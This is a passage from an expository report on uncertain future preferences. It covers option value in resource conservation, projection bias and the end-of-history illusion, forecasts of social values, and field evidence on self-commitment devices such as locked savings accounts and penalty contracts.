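If a and b are both 0.4, later people will get either 1.4 or 0.6 times as much satisfaction from oil as we do. If the two are equally likely, Γ = 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. The planner then expects any oil left when tastes change to be worth what it would have been worth if they had not changed, so her best plan stays the same. Beltratti and colleagues prove that uncertainty of this kind does not affect how much oil people should use now, even if nobody knows when the change will come.

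If q is 0.7, Γ = 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.16, and the planner should save more. Suppose there are two generations, 100 barrels, no discounting and logarithmic utility. The first generation should then use 100/(1 + Γ) barrels, which is 50 when Γ is 1 and about 46 when Γ is 1.16. If q were 0.3, Γ would be 0.84 and the first generation should use about 54. Whether the present should use more or less therefore depends on the expected direction of the change.

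This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, even though using up oil is irreversible, because learning the second generation's factor would not change how the oil is used later. The second generation will use every barrel it inherits whether its factor is 1.4 or 0.6. Several later generations with the same factor would also divide the oil the same way in either case, because multiplying all their satisfactions by one number does not change which division is best. The owner of the preserved land, in contrast, decides what to do with it based on what she learns.

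The information would be valuable if it came sooner. If the first generation knew that the factor would be 1.4, it should leave 58 barrels, and if it knew that the factor would be 0.6, it should leave 37 or 38. But it has to decide before anyone knows the factor, and once the factor is known, no decision depends on it. The quasi-option value is zero because saving an extra barrel does not let anyone respond to the information.

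This result depends on two assumptions that limit how widely it applies. First, the planner cares about the average across possible tastes and gives no extra weight to the chance of leaving too little for people who turn out to need oil badly. A planner who thought that outcome especially bad would save more than half even if Γ were 1. Second, the planner can compare the strength of different generations' satisfactions, as the factors 1.4 and 0.6 require. This raises the same problem of scale as comparing the saver's two selves, but it is harder to solve here because nobody can remember both generations' valuations, as the saver could at least try to do with her own.

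### When people value the forest itself

Beltratti and colleagues also consider resources that people value for their own sake, such as a landscape or a region's biodiversity. In this version, people get satisfaction both from using the resource and from the stock that remains, and only their satisfaction from the stock will change. Learning matters again in this case.

Suppose felling a forest yields 10 units of timber benefit whenever it is done, and a later generation will value the standing forest at either 14 or 6, with equal chance. The average is 10, so Γ is 1. If we ignore the forest's value in the meantime, felling it now and keeping it for ever are both worth 10. Leaving the decision to the later generation raises the expected value to 12, because they will keep the forest if they value it at 14 and fell it for 10 if they value it at 6. Tastes aren't expected to change on average,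 but uncertainty about them favours leaving the forest standing, because the later generation can still get 10 from felling it however little they value forests.

In the model, a planner can fell any fraction of the forest, and it is usually best to keep some of it for ever. Suppose satisfaction from the standing forest is logarithmic, and the best permanent stock would be 50 units if tastes never changed. A 40 per cent rise in the value of the stock would raise the best permanent stock to 70, and a 40 per cent fall would lower it to 30. Before anyone knows which change will come, it is best to stop felling at a stock between 30 and 70. Beltratti and colleagues prove that this stock can be above or below 50, and that it is below 50 if the chance of a rise is small. A planner who expects people to value the forest much less in future has a reason to begin felling early, because it is better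 to spread the timber over time than to use it all after the change. So even in this model, the direction of the expected change can outweigh the value of waiting.

They also conjecture that being able to fall back on timber makes the best plan more cautious, much as a safe investment can encourage people to save, but they could not prove it. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, show that even the simpler rule, to conserve more if later preferences will on average be greener, relies on the special assumption that the pleasure people take in the environment does not depend on how much else they consume. Without that assumption, whether to conserve more also depends on how impatient the society is, how fast the environment recovers, how much of it is left and how soon preferences are likely to change.

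How much of a natural resource we leave may also affect what later people want. In *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences*, Ayong Le Kama makes the probability of a change in preferences depend on how much of the resource remains. People who grow up without forests may not miss them, and Beltratti and colleagues mention that our descendants may live in a more synthetic world and be pleased with it. Their contentment, like the recruit's approval of enlisting, would be poor evidence that depleting the resource was right.

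### General wealth or a particular forest

The economist Robert Solow argued that because we don't know what future generations will want, we cannot owe them any particular thing, and we do better to leave them a general capacity to produce whatever they do want. In a 1992 lecture published by Resources, he interpreted sustainability as a duty to preserve productive capacity for the indefinite future. On this view, a society may use up a nonrenewable resource if it replaces that resource with something else.

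In the land example, suppose the present generation develops the land but consumes only 4 of its 6 units, as it would have done under preservation, and invests the other 2. At 3 per cent a year, the investment will be worth slightly more than 3 after 14 years. The later generation will then have 6 from the developed land and 3 from the investment, a total of 9 whatever its tastes. Preservation would have given it either 12 or 6, which also averages 9. With a longer delay or a higher return, development and investment would leave the later generation more on average than preservation, as long as the present generation actually saves the 2 units.

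Solow agrees with Arrow and Fisher that ignorance of later tastes is a reason to leave people flexible, but they disagree about which asset does this best. Money can be used for more purposes than a forest can. But the owner of a forest can turn it into money, and no amount of money will buy back an ancient forest. Solow's argument is therefore strongest for resources such as copper or oil, which people want for what they can make with them and can often replace.

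Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had already explained why replacement has limits. Farmers can use manufactured fertiliser in place of organisms that fix nitrogen in the soil, though heavy use causes environmental problems of its own. But they think some ecosystem services, including regulating the climate and cycling nutrients, have no substitute. They also point out that we may not know what we are replacing. Botanists had recently found a wild relative of maize in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. Unlike farmed maize, it grew back every year, and a successful hybrid might have saved American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ploughing, a figure Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. Anyone who had cleared the area before the discovery would not have known how much to invest in compensation.

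If later people value the land at 12 because of something only the land can provide, an extra 3 units of other goods compensates them less than the calculation implies. The calculation assumes that a unit of money and a unit of forest are interchangeable to them, and we know too little about their preferences to assume that in every case. The most plausible reading of Solow's principle is as a general rule that allows exceptions where a substitute is unlikely.

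### Two meanings of irreversibility

Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who stress irreversibility mean one of two more specific things.

One kind of irreversibility is the loss of flexibility, which is Arrow and Fisher's concern. A decision is irreversible in this sense if it uses up something we might later wish we still had, so it is worth paying a premium to delay the decision until we know more. The second kind is the loss of something unlike anything else. If tigers die out, the money people would have paid to save them does not replace them, because people do not value tigers in the way they value money. Sunstein notes that this does not make tigers infinitely valuable. This is a reason to consider what kind of loss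 extinction is, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it.

The two ideas can lead to different conclusions. Suppose we became certain that nobody after us would care about tigers. We would lose no useful flexibility by letting them die out, so the first idea would give us no reason to save them. Someone who holds the second could still think the world had lost something irreplaceable. But that judgement is ours, and presenting it as a forecast of what our descendants will want would be misleading.

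The idea of keeping options open is hard to apply because both acting and waiting may be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody can recover the money spent on a power station built to reduce emissions. Some analysts have therefore cited uncertainty as a reason to cut emissions sooner, and others as a reason to wait.

Summers and Zeckhauser use a two-period model to show that uncertainty about the damage from emissions can justify cutting either less or more at first. The damage is high or low with equal chance, and policymakers learn which after the first period. If they knew in advance, they would make half the total cuts in each period. In one version, total damage rises with the square of emissions, and the high damage rate is three times the low one. If each further cut costs barely more than the last, policymakers should make only 38 per cent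 of the expected cuts in the first period, since they can make large cuts cheaply later if the damage proves high. If further cuts become expensive very quickly, they should make 52 per cent in the first period, because a rush of cuts later would cost too much. The same reasoning applies if policymakers instead learn how much later generations mind the damage.

Similar complications arise when a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much of a forest to fell. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing in such cases. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the reason to hold back from an irreversible step applies in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. A poor community that needs timber this winter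 may be in that position.

### How likely must the higher valuation be?

In the land example, the two values were equally likely. Suppose instead that later people will value the land at 12 with probability p and at 0 otherwise. Developing now still yields 12. Preserving forever yields 4 + 12p, and preserving and then deciding yields 10 + 6p.

If p is below one third, the present generation should develop the land, despite its uncertainty. If p is between one third and two thirds, preservation is worthwhile only because the later generation can decide what to do with the land. The case for preservation in this range depends on uncertainty about what the later generation will prefer, and it doesn't require predicting that later people will care more about nature than we do. If p is above two thirds, preservation would be better than development even if the later generation had no choice, so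 the expected preference is enough to justify it.

There is no middle range for a resource like Beltratti's oil, which every generation will use up whatever it learns. Someone who wants to save more of it because tastes may change has to argue that demand for it will probably grow.

There is some reason to expect future generations to value the environment more than we do. Summers and Zeckhauser argue that richer societies pay more for natural amenities and good health, and that manufactured goods will continue to get cheaper. They imagine people in the far future giving up dozens of times as many televisions as we would for an authentic wilderness experience. They base this guess about the direction of change on casual observation, but it has the advantage of relying on income and scarcity as well as on changes in taste.

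The few attempts to measure these effects suggest that the expected direction of change in value can matter more than uncertainty about it. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it. But this effect was considerably less important than the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and the likelihood that forest would become more valuable as it became scarcer. In contrast, a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found that people wanted compensation for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more, equal to more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvements. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and they were thinking about what they themselves might learn in a year, which is a poor guide to the value of waiting to learn another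 generation's tastes.

Whatever p is, preserving the land forever is no better in this example than preserving it now and letting the later generation decide. The two plans are equally good only if later people are certain to want the land preserved, in which case they would preserve it anyway. Not knowing their preferences can therefore justify banning logging today, but not banning it permanently. To justify a permanent ban, the current generation has to claim that it knows what the land is worth better than its successors will, or that it is protecting the generations after them.

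## How accurately can later preferences be predicted?

The saver considering a lock has to predict what she will want in February, while a generation that permanently bans logging has to predict what people will want long after it has died. Most people can predict which way their tastes will change over the next few hours or days, but they underestimate how much. They also seem to expect too little change over months and years, although psychologists dispute the size of this error. Some people predict their own lapses of self-control accurately, especially with practice. Forecasts of a society's future values have a poor record, except where younger generations with different values are replacing older ones.

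### Tastes that rise and fall

Loewenstein and colleagues give a simple formula for *projection bias*, the tendency to expect later preferences to be too much like present ones. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state is anything that affects her tastes, such as hunger, habit or the weather. If she is now in state s′, she predicts that in state s she will get

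(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

This α ranges from 0, where a person predicts her future tastes correctly, to 1, where she expects her present tastes to last. Suppose a hungry shopper values a pie at 10 but will value it at 4 next week, when she will be full. With α = 0.5, she predicts a value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, so she orders the pie for next week instead of a salad that she values at 6 whether hungry or full. Present bias cannot explain this mistake, because she would eat either dish next week.

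One experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review suggests how large α can be. People who had received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group's average guess was a little over halfway from its own valuation to the other group's, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. These were guesses about other people, but in another study people who imagined owning a mug also underestimated how much they would ask for it once they had it.

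Hunger is a harder test of the theory because everyone has long experience of it. In the snack experiment, Read and van Leeuwen approached 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later at one of those two times, which made four groups of 50.

| When choosing ahead | On the day | Chose an unhealthy snack ahead | Chose one on the day |
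|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People who chose ahead allowed for how hungry they would be. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent ordered an unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry again, but only 42 per cent ordered one for just after lunch. Their present hunger also affected the order, although it would not affect what they wanted a week later. Being hungry when they chose raised the share who ordered an unhealthy snack by 22 percentage points if they were going to be hungry and by 16 points if they were going to be full.

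*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) looks for the same error in mail orders of cold-weather items. A customer who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it, and so be more likely to return it. The paper estimates that when the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower, the probability of a return rises by 3.95 per cent. The effect is small, but returns probably reveal only some of the mistakes, because sending a coat back is a nuisance and many people keep purchases they regret.

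Weather affects even purchases that are expensive and hard to return, such as cars. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. Americans bought more convertibles when the weather was warm and sunny and more four-wheel-drive vehicles when it was cold or snowy, even though most buyers would own the car through every season. Bonan et al. (2024) found a similar pattern at an Italian online retailer, which sold more air conditioners and fewer tumble dryers on hot days.

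Buyers may make these purchases even if they predict their tastes correctly. A buyer might know exactly how much she will enjoy a convertible in the rain but fail to think about rain on a sunny day. Busse and her co-authors consider this explanation as well as projection bias. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, a working-paper version of the Italian study, also suggests that memory and attention could explain its results. On hot days, customers looking for air conditioners also searched less and chose less efficient models. Under either explanation, a choice about the distant future depends too much on the day someone makes it.

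Loewenstein and colleagues point out that errors in predicting later preferences need not cancel out. If someone has a single chance to buy, she is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But if she can buy on any day and cannot easily undo the purchase, one unusually sunny day is enough to make her buy a convertible. The same should apply to an irrevocable constraint, which a person can adopt in any mood and cannot undo when the mood passes.

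Loewenstein and colleagues say that virtually all the evidence they know of fits projection bias. One possible exception they allow is noise, which people expect to get used to but tend to find more irritating over time. Read and van Leeuwen cite other studies that also seem to be exceptions. In these, people overestimated how much they would tire of eating the same food or hearing the same music repeatedly, and people who chose several snacks in advance asked for more variety than they later wanted. Projection bias therefore generally holds for appetites and moods, but someone with a mistaken theory about how tastes change can also overestimate the change.

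### Change over years

Long-term forecasts often go wrong because people underestimate how well they will adapt. On a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 1, perfect health, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. The two groups may have understood the scale differently. But Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study that questioned people on the waiting list for a kidney transplant and questioned them again a year later. Those who received a kidney had overestimated their later quality of life, while those who did not had underestimated it. In some cases, asking people to think carefully about how they would adapt improved their predictions.

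Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked whether people foresee changes in their characters and values. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them women recruited through a television show's website. Some participants described themselves now and ten years earlier, while others described themselves now and as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered.

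At every age, people predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the past ten. This was true of personality, of ten basic values such as security and success, and of preferences such as a favourite kind of music or holiday. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50. In a separate study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while those asked about their favourite band from ten years earlier would pay only $80 to see it that week.

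The comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. It was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change.

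That check has two weaknesses. Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objects that the American survey used a different personality questionnaire. The check also compares answers given nine years apart with answers given in one sitting. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next even if they have not changed, so 0.52 probably overstates the real change. If so, people who remembered just as much change were exaggerating to some extent.

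Jarrett also repeats a more basic objection. Suppose a woman's extraversion is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 point over the next decade. Her best single prediction is no change, but in ten years she will correctly report a change of 1 point. This would count as an illusion in the study, even though she made no mistake. The questions about preferences have a similar flaw. If each of five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing, the best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet on average two will change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and they still found a gap. The concert prices are harder to defend as evidence because, as Jarrett says, a band may have made some bad albums in the meantime.

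Following the same people over time is a better method. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. On average, both groups changed more than they had predicted. They also changed more than they later remembered, which is the opposite of what the critics suspected. The gap between predicted and remembered change, which the 2013 study measured, was about a quarter as large as the gap between predicted and actual change.

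The students were especially bad at foreseeing decline. In the first group, those whose personality scores got worse fell by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale, but had predicted an improvement of almost 4. Those who improved gained 13 points and had predicted nearly 8. Some of the measured change will again have been random variation in how people answer. The general pattern did not appear with the ten-question personality test, whose scores were more consistent over two weeks than those of the shorter test. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, but the students' optimism matters because someone who assumes she will only become wiser has good reason to leave her later choices unconstrained.

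Other results suggest that expecting little change can be reasonable. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, surveyed 2,390 American adults three times, about nine years apart. Average life satisfaction hardly changed. When predicting how much their own satisfaction would change, 38 per cent of people were accurate, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent too little. Younger people were usually too optimistic and older people too pessimistic. But being satisfied with life is different from wanting particular things, so these results are only weak evidence that people can predict their preferences.

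*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* defends the forecasters more directly. It reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but did not expect either trait to change over the next ten. Openness tends to rise until adolescence and then stay level until old age. Perhaps these people had a roughly accurate idea of how personality develops and applied it to themselves.

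The latest large study supports Quoidbach and colleagues' general claim, although it did not ask people about their own futures. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated personality traits among the most stable. But when the researchers examined surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, they found that personality changed about as much as characteristics such as self-esteem and life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Average extraversion, which participants had rated the most stable characteristic, was 0.78 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15.

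People probably underestimate how much they will change over a decade, but by less than the original study implied. An average trend, such as the decline in extraversion, can improve a forecast, but it is a weak guide to how any one person will change. The average change among Molouki's students was usually close to zero because about as many got worse as got better.

Justifying a constraint also depends on whether people can predict which value they will put first when two conflict. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 124 British students how important various values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in the future. Students who were asked about wealth, power, equality and helpfulness expected all of these to become more important to them. But when researchers measure how values change, concern for oneself usually rises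 as concern for others falls. A student who expects to care more about both has not predicted whether she will keep a pledge to give away part of her income. The young Pyotr needed to make this kind of prediction about himself, and he did so by watching what happened to other young socialists instead of imagining his own future.

### Foreseeing one's own lapses

A person can predict her tastes correctly and still be wrong about her self-control. A dieter may know exactly how good the pie will taste but wrongly believe she will turn it down, whereas the shopper with projection bias misjudges how much she will enjoy it.

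Read and van Leeuwen's experiment helps to separate the two errors. People who were full both when they chose in advance and on the day could predict their later appetite from their present one, but 26 per cent chose an unhealthy snack in advance and 70 per cent did on the day. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it, but they expect their later selves to show restraint that they will not show now. Read and van Leeuwen did not ask participants to predict whether they would switch, so the results cannot show whether they would have predicted it correctly.

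Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked people to predict their own later choices. They offered people various wages for tedious transcription work and let them decide how much to do, either immediately or on a later date. People chose to do 10 to 12 per cent less work when it was immediate than when it was in the future, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83. When predicting how much they would choose once the day arrived, they made almost no allowance for this difference, so in this report's terms they were nearly naive.

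Borrowers seem to predict their own behaviour better. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed customers of a large American payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again within eight weeks, and 74 per cent did so. The least experienced quarter underestimated the chance, but the others were right on average. Experts whom the researchers consulted had expected borrowers to underestimate it by far more.

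Practice is the most natural explanation for the difference. A payday borrower finds out every few weeks whether she managed without another loan, and failure is expensive, whereas few people have ever had to predict how much transcription they will do on a future day. The experienced borrowers may also have been more realistic from the beginning, if customers who badly misjudged themselves stopped taking out such loans.

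An accurate prediction of behaviour does not reveal the reason for it. A woman may expect to borrow again because she foresees a temptation to spend, or because she foresees that her wages will not cover the rent. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of temptation by offering borrowers a reward for staying out of debt. Borrowers valued the offer more than their own predictions of earning it would justify, which suggests that they wanted the reward partly to influence their own later behaviour. This valuation is better evidence for a constraint than the forecast alone, because it suggests that borrowers disapprove of what they expect to do.

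People's forecasts of their own lapses deserve considerable trust when the lapses recur every few weeks and have obvious bad effects. A first-time borrower's forecast, or a student's estimate of how hard she will work, deserves much less.

### Whole populations

Some public values change within a few decades, while others barely change. In Gallup's surveys, 27 per cent of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71 per cent did in 2022. About half said in 1975 that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, and about half still said so in 2023. A forecaster in the 1970s who assumed that all moral opinions change at the same rate would have been badly wrong about at least one of these questions.

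The best-known successful forecast relied on differences between generations. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart reported that younger Western Europeans were more likely than their elders to put free speech and a say in decisions ahead of order and economic security. He thought people form these priorities in youth and largely keep them, so he predicted that the new priorities would spread as older people died. After reviewing surveys up to 2006, he concluded that they had spread. Inglehart was judging his own prediction, but he had published it decades before the later surveys and had explained why he expected the change.

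Predicting future opinion from the views of today's young people works only for values that people keep as they get older. It would have greatly underestimated the change on same-sex marriage. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the change between 1988 and 2010 came from Americans changing their minds, and less from younger generations replacing older ones.

Expertise alone does not seem to make forecasts of social change much more accurate. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of researchers received past data on matters such as political preferences, polarisation and racial bias, and forecast each month of the following year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the future would resemble the historical average, or the combined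 guesses of ordinary members of the public. Teams with expertise in the particular subject were more accurate, as were those that used simpler models. The forecast period began early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so the results may understate how well experts can predict in calmer times. Because it lasted only a year, the results also give no reason to trust experts' forecasts over fifty years.

Theories that predict values over longer periods have had mixed results. Some social scientists expected other countries to adopt the values of Western democracies as they grew richer and more connected. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using surveys of 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They found that values had moved further apart worldwide, especially on tolerance and self-expression, although neighbouring countries had become more alike. A forecast based on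 trends in Western Europe would have poorly predicted what people elsewhere came to want.

Researchers can use generational replacement to forecast preferences reasonably well for perhaps twenty or thirty years, because most of the adults of that period are already alive and can be asked what they value. The forecast is good only for values that people tend to keep. It does not cover people who have not yet been born, who are most of the people that a permanent logging ban or an unamendable law would bind.

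## How does a mistaken expectation change the verdict?

Anyone who constrains later choices has to rely on forecasts of future preferences, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. Whether a mistake makes the constraint a bad one depends on what the forecaster got wrong, how badly, and what the constraint does when the facts turn out differently.

### Four kinds of error

The saver from the earlier example has a budget of 1, logarithmic utility and a β of 0.5. She expects her taste for immediate spending, θ, to be 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance. By her earlier self's ranking, full freedom is worth −1.493 and fixing her immediate spending at 0.5 is worth −1.386, so the constraint gains her 0.107.

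She may be wrong about the strength of her present bias. If her β is really 0.9, freedom would have been worth −1.379, and the constraint leaves her 0.007 worse off. If she has no bias, it leaves her 0.010 worse off. The opposite mistake is much worse here, because a saver who wrongly thinks she is unbiased, and so leaves herself free, loses the whole 0.107. The difference between the two mistakes would be smaller if her possible tastes were further apart, since flexibility would then be worth more.

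Present bias is also hard to measure. In *Temptation* (2024), workers divided a workload between two weeks. Their average β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, was 0.581 when their decision was certain to take effect. It was 1.009, showing no detectable bias, when each decision had only a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, as is common in such experiments. A bank that relied on the usual method might conclude that its clients had no use for a locked account.

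The saver may be wrong about her later tastes. Suppose θ turns out to be twice what she expected, either 1.6 or 2.4. Fixing her spending at 0.5 is then worth −2.079 and freedom is worth −2.041, so the constraint leaves her 0.038 worse off and the verdict reverses. Her later self would still overspend if free, but even her earlier self would now want to spend 0.615 or 0.706, well above 0.5.

Her *circumstances* may also change. Suppose she has locked away 0.5 for later and then loses income she would have spent now. The lock is still better than leaving her free to spend until she has lost about 24 per cent of her total budget. Beyond that point, it leaves her so little to live on now that overspending would have done less harm.

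Finally, she may misjudge *how binding the constraint will be*. Suppose the bank charges her 5 per cent of her budget to break the lock. The fee deters her when θ is 0.8, but when θ is 1.2 she pays it and overspends. The arrangement is worth −1.501, slightly less than having no lock. A fee of 9 per cent would have deterred her in both cases and given her the lock's full benefit.

A constraint can also be more restrictive than people expect. In Mindanao, 62 savers locked their money until they reached a target sum, and Ashraf and colleagues found that only six had reached it after a year. *When Commitment Fails* tested the same kind of account at another bank, where two of the 39 clients with a target reached it. If clients gave up, dormancy fees might eventually consume their locked savings.

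### How likely must the error be?

The constraint is better on average as long as the probability that the saver's tastes will double is below about 74 per cent, so the mere possibility of doubling is not a good reason to reject it. She gains 0.107 from the constraint if her tastes don't double and loses 0.038 if they do. At even odds, the constraint has an expected value of −1.733, compared with −1.767 for leaving her free to choose.

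The threshold is this high because the loss is only about a third of the gain. If the loss were ten times the gain, a 9 per cent chance of error would be enough reason to reject the constraint. Someone who objects that a forecast might be wrong therefore has to say how likely the error is and how much harm it would do.

In this example, the saver was right to set a limit despite her mistaken expectation, but she set it too low. Had she known that her tastes would double, she would have fixed her spending at 0.667 instead of 0.5. That would have been worth −1.910, about 0.13 better than leaving herself free.

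### Why a nearly correct belief can be the worst

People who misjudge their own present bias will also misjudge how strongly the penalties they choose for themselves will bind them. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, explain why this can leave people worse off than if they had never tried to control themselves.

The saver takes 6 at date 1 when she could wait for 10 at date 2. Suppose that at date 0 she can set a penalty that she will pay at date 1 if she takes the 6. With β = 0.5, she will value waiting at 5, so a penalty of 1 is just enough to make her wait, assuming she waits when indifferent. She chooses the smallest penalty that she thinks will work.

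| What she believes β to be | Penalty she sets | What she does at date 1 | Value to her at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | None | Takes the 6 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | Takes the 6 and pays | 2.75 |
| 0.51 | 0.9 | Takes the 6 and pays | 2.55 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1 | Waits for the 10 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | Waits for the 10 | 5 |

Among savers who underestimate their bias, those who underestimate it least do worst, because they set the largest penalties and the penalties still don't work. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that educating people about their bias can make them worse off.

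In the model, setting up a penalty also takes effort. A gambler has to get himself excluded from each casino, and the further he wants to make himself travel to gamble, the more exclusions he needs. Someone who overestimates his bias therefore sets up a larger penalty than he needs, but he usually still benefits. If he is extremely pessimistic, he may decide that self-control takes too much effort and give up.

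A person benefits greatly from treating the truth as a serious possibility. Suppose the saver thinks her β is either 0.5, the true value, or 0.55. If she considers 0.5 unlikely, she may choose the weaker penalty, but once she considers it likely enough, she will choose the penalty that works. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that moving probability onto the true value never makes a person worse off, but moving it to a value that is only closer to the truth often does. Telling the saver that she is "more impatient than she thinks" could therefore harm her, whereas telling her the correct figure would help.

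The result depends on the saver being able to set the penalty precisely and having to take all of the 6 or none of it. If the bank offered only whole-number penalties, the saver who believed that β was 0.51 would choose 1, which would work. If she could take any part of the 6, even a weak penalty might reduce how much she took. The result also changes under Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, in which a penalty makes the tempting option less attractive as well as deterring people from choosing it. This gives people a reason to set a penalty above the minimum needed, so a small error need not make it fail.

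People who understand their bias have a reason to be cautious about commitment contracts when their future circumstances are uncertain. In the model in *When Commitment Fails*, a saver who loses her income may have to pay the penalty however disciplined she is, so people who know they need a large penalty may refuse the contract altogether.

### What happened when people bound themselves

Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 clients of the Mindanao bank and randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered one group the locked account, urged another to save more in ordinary accounts, and left the third alone. After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the lock than among those left alone, roughly 80 per cent of what they had held before. The advantage over clients urged to save was less certain.

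Savers varied widely around the average. Half of the 202 accounts received no deposit after the opening 100 pesos. J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021) found a similar pattern in a review of 21 commitment savings products. More than a fifth of the people offered each product opened an account, and formal savings increased in many places, but not everyone who opened an account used it.

The Mindanao lock stopped people from withdrawing money but did not require them to deposit any. In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John tested a stricter contract with 913 people on low incomes in the same part of the Philippines. Everyone received help with a savings plan. Half were then invited to make the plan binding by promising a deposit every week or two. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank would close the account and give a penalty they had chosen to charity.

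About 27 per cent of the people offered this contract accepted it. By the dates when they planned to spend the money, people offered the contract had saved an average of 429 pesos more than people offered no commitment. An account like the original lock added only 148 pesos. But 63 of the 114 people who signed the contract defaulted, and 31 of them lost everything they had deposited. Four in five signers had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed.

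Bad luck does not seem to explain most of the defaults. Sudden emergencies should have spread defaults over the life of the contracts, but 35 clients, almost a third of everyone who signed, made no deposit after the opening one. The survey recorded emergencies at only about 3 per cent a week. People who showed signs of present bias but said they felt little temptation were more likely to sign up and then default, as one would expect if they had underestimated how much pressure they needed.

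Other errors probably contributed. Clients with little say over the household budget were no less likely to sign but defaulted more often, which suggests they had not foreseen arguments at home about the weekly deposit. Clients also tended to overestimate their future incomes, but those who defaulted did not overestimate significantly more than those who succeeded.

Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, found even less benefit. They studied about 1,700 adults in rural Punjab, India, who had high blood pressure or a high risk of it. Participants could pay in advance for three doctor's visits over six months, and some could choose how much money to put at stake. About 14 per cent bought such a contract at full price, and between 26 and 39 per cent bought one at a discount.

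The contracts hardly changed how many people saw the doctor. In the full-price groups, slightly under 10 per cent made at least one visit, compared with 8.9 per cent of those who paid at each visit. Depending on the contract, between 62 and 77 per cent of buyers never went. Bai and colleagues estimate that the average β was 0.365, while people believed on average that it was 0.795. They calculate that a slightly stronger contract would have increased people's losses, as Heidhues and Kőszegi's theory predicts when the stronger contract is still too weak.

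These estimates of β rely partly on who bought the contracts, and therefore on the assumption that people buy commitment because they know they need it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested that assumption with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if they visited at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. For a target of 12 visits, 49 per cent chose the conditional payment. The conditional payment appeared to work, since members randomly assigned to it made 3.5 more visits.

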